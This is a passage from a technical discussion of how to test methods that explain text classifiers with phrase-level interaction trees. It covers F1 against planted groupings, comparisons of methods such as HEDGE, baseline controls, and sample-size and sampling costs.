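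F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"Unlabelled" means only the boundaries of a phrase count, not its grammatical type. Single words and the whole sentence should be excluded because they appear in every tree.

For "not very good but quite funny", the correct tree could contain "very good", "not very good", "quite funny" and "but quite funny". A right-branching tree, which splits off one word at a time from the left, contains the last two of these four phrases, so it has an F1 of 0.5 without using the network. A left-branching tree scores 0.25, and a tree drawn at random from all 42 possible binary trees scores 0.29 on average.

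Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured F1 and recall on 2,048 logical formulas with 11 inputs. Half the formulas joined AND groups with OR, and the rest joined OR groups with AND. All figures are percentages.

| Tree | Recall, AND groups | Recall, OR groups | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' method | 96.6 | 98.9 | 45.3 |
| Merging the largest signed interaction | 99.8 | 0.0 | 23.0 |
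| Merging the largest interaction, ignoring sign | 61.3 | 61.2 | 29.8 |
| HEDGE | 99.8 | 0.0 | 23.0 |
| Random | 27.8 (average) | | 13.2 |
| Left- or right-branching | 18.1 (average) | | 8.4 |

The F1 scores look poor even when recall is nearly perfect because most joins in the tree have nothing to match. A binary tree over 11 inputs has ten joins, but the formulas contain only a few true groups. A tester should report the highest possible F1 alongside the result, or plant rules that combine exactly two parts at a time.

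HEDGE found almost every AND group but no OR groups, probably because two inputs joined by OR have a negative interaction. Once one is on, the other adds nothing. HEDGE cuts where the signed interaction is lowest, so it tends to split such inputs early. A test with only AND groups would not have revealed this failure.

*Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) used the opposite ground truth for OR. Its method looked for groups of inputs that reinforce each other, so a correct answer had to put inputs joined by OR in separate groups. The method scored at least 0.999 on each of three sets of 10,000 formulas, but an older pairwise method scored at least 0.996, so the test barely distinguished them. Random grouping scored about 0.5.

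The interaction-tree paper's definition suits phrase hierarchies better than the other paper's, because a phrase hierarchy has to group words that reverse each other as well as words that reinforce each other. But the other paper's rule for addition is useful. It allows any grouping of added terms, because they don't interact. A phrase test should likewise allow any grouping of words that don't interact, or it will penalise a tree for an arbitrary choice.

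A method that does well on logical formulas can still build a poor tree for words. The method of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues merges the neighbours with the highest interaction density. This density is the size of their interaction divided by a total that also includes their interactions with adjacent groups and their individual contributions. In the toy model, the density is 1 / (1 + 0 + 3.17 + 0.17) = 0.23 for "not" and "very", and 0 for "very" and "good", because their interaction averages out to zero, so the method would join "not very" first.

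### What a tree of adjacent words leaves out

The toy model's strongest two-word effect is the -3 between "not" and "good". A tree that joins only adjacent words has no node for that pair. The tree in the example adds this effect to a three-word effect of -2 and shows only the total, -5, at the top join.

A tree can therefore omit an important fact about the model even when every node score is exactly right. Suppose a second model is identical except that it outputs 1 for "not good" instead of -2. It treats "not good" as mild praise, but its tree has the same five scores.

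A reader can measure this gap by using the tree as a formula. For any set of words, the reader adds up the scores of the single words present and the interaction at each join whose words are all present. The example tree predicts -1 + 2 = 1 for "not good", an error of 3, and gets the other seven rows right. Its R² over the eight rows is 0.67, the same as the best additive fit. A tree that joined "not" and "good" first would have an R² of 0.96, with its only error on "very good".

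However, that tree has no node for "very good". Any binary tree over three words can show only one of the three pairs. Dropping the adjacency rule lets the tree show a better pair, but showing all three requires overlapping groups, as in the formulas of Kang and colleagues.

It is unclear how often this matters in real networks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues checked whether any non-adjacent pair had a higher interaction density than the pair their method merged. For BERT on film reviews, this happened in at most 3% of cases at each of the first five merges, compared with 6% to 19% for an LSTM. But Ju and colleagues found that unrestricted trees did better than adjacent ones for BERT on similar reviews. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies define interactions differently and Ju and colleagues judged trees by removing words. Reporting R² for both the best adjacent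 tree and the best unrestricted tree would show directly how much the adjacency rule lowers R².

### Controls

A method's score means little until the tester knows what someone could achieve without looking inside the network.

| Control | What a high score for it would mean |
|---|---|
| Random tree | The sentences are too short for the grouping score to be informative |
| Right-branching tree | The planted phrases mostly build up from the right |
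| Parser's tree | English grammar alone gives away the planted grouping |
| Phrase fed in alone | The target is close to what the network outputs for the phrase by itself |
| Same method on a network with random weights | The method gets its tree from the text or the network's design, not from what the network learned |

The right-branching control can outscore a network's trees. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared the trees they extracted from several networks with a parser's trees. Among the five networks that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, BERT's trees had the highest F1, at 36%. Random trees scored 15% and right-branching trees scored 60%. A planted test could weaken this control by placing the invented negators and intensifiers after the phrase in half the sentences.

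Some methods also learn from a parser. *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds trees that can join distant words, and part of its method learns to reproduce the distances between words in a parser's tree. The paper tests the method with AOPC and running time. In a planted test, such a method could recover an English-like rule from the grammar it learned rather than from the model, so some planted rules should group words in ways that a parser would not.

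Jin and colleagues' Direct Feed control feeds the model the phrase alone. For BERT, they did this by switching off attention to every token outside the phrase except the special classification token. If the target is the keep-only score and the tester removes words in the same way, the control is perfect by definition, apart from the need to subtract the output for empty text. It needs only one run of the model per node. A more complicated method can't improve on its node values, so it has to offer something else, such as a better grouping or a score that measures something different.

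The random-weights control needs two separate scores. The method's trees should match the planted trees no better than chance, because the network hasn't learned the rule. But the method's node values should still match the random network's own outputs. If they don't, the method is inaccurate even about a network that hasn't learned the rule.

### How many sentences and networks

Nodes in the same sentence share words, so their errors are related. The tester should average within each sentence and calculate uncertainty across sentences. If F1 has a standard deviation of 0.25 between sentences, about 600 sentences give a 95% margin of error of 0.02. With one join per sentence, 600 sentences would be enough to estimate the share of correct signs to within 4 percentage points.

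Using more sentences can't make up for testing only one network. Zhou and colleagues found that the attention given to planted articles varied widely between training runs. Suppose a method's average F1 varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.10. With ten networks, the margin of error is then about 0.07, however many sentences the tester uses. The tester should also run every method on the same sentences and networks, so that the uncertainty of the difference between two methods' scores can be calculated directly.

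Testing every subset of the words in 600 ten-word sentences on ten networks takes about 6 million runs, which is practical for a small classifier. With sixteen-word sentences, it takes about 390 million.

### Longer inputs

The full set of subsets quickly becomes impossible, but many targets don't need it:

| Words | All subsets | Runs of adjacent words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 55 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 136 |
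| 20 | 1,048,576 | 210 |
| 200 | about 10⁶⁰ | 20,100 |

A binary tree over 200 words has 399 nodes, so the tester can get every keep-only or removal target with about 400 runs. The same runs also give the interaction at each join with no other words present. Scores that average over contexts, such as Shapley values, need sampling on long texts, as does R² over all subsets.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that their estimates of Shapley values became stable at about 1,000 samples, although BERT needed more than the other networks. For a ten-word text, sampling therefore saves little or nothing over running all 1,024 subsets. For long texts, Kang and colleagues and *ProxySPEX* fit formulas to sampled subsets. These formulas can also estimate effects between distant words.

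Muschalik and colleagues found that the best sampling method depends on the application. A tester should therefore compare several sampling methods on short sentences, where the exact answer is available, before using one on longer texts. The sampling error has to be small compared with the differences between explanation methods. If an interaction's margin of error includes zero, its sign shouldn't be scored as correct or incorrect.

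The tester can also treat whole phrases or sentences as the units. A 12-sentence review has only 4,096 subsets of sentences, so the tester can check exactly how the sentences combine. The groupings inside each sentence would then need a separate test.
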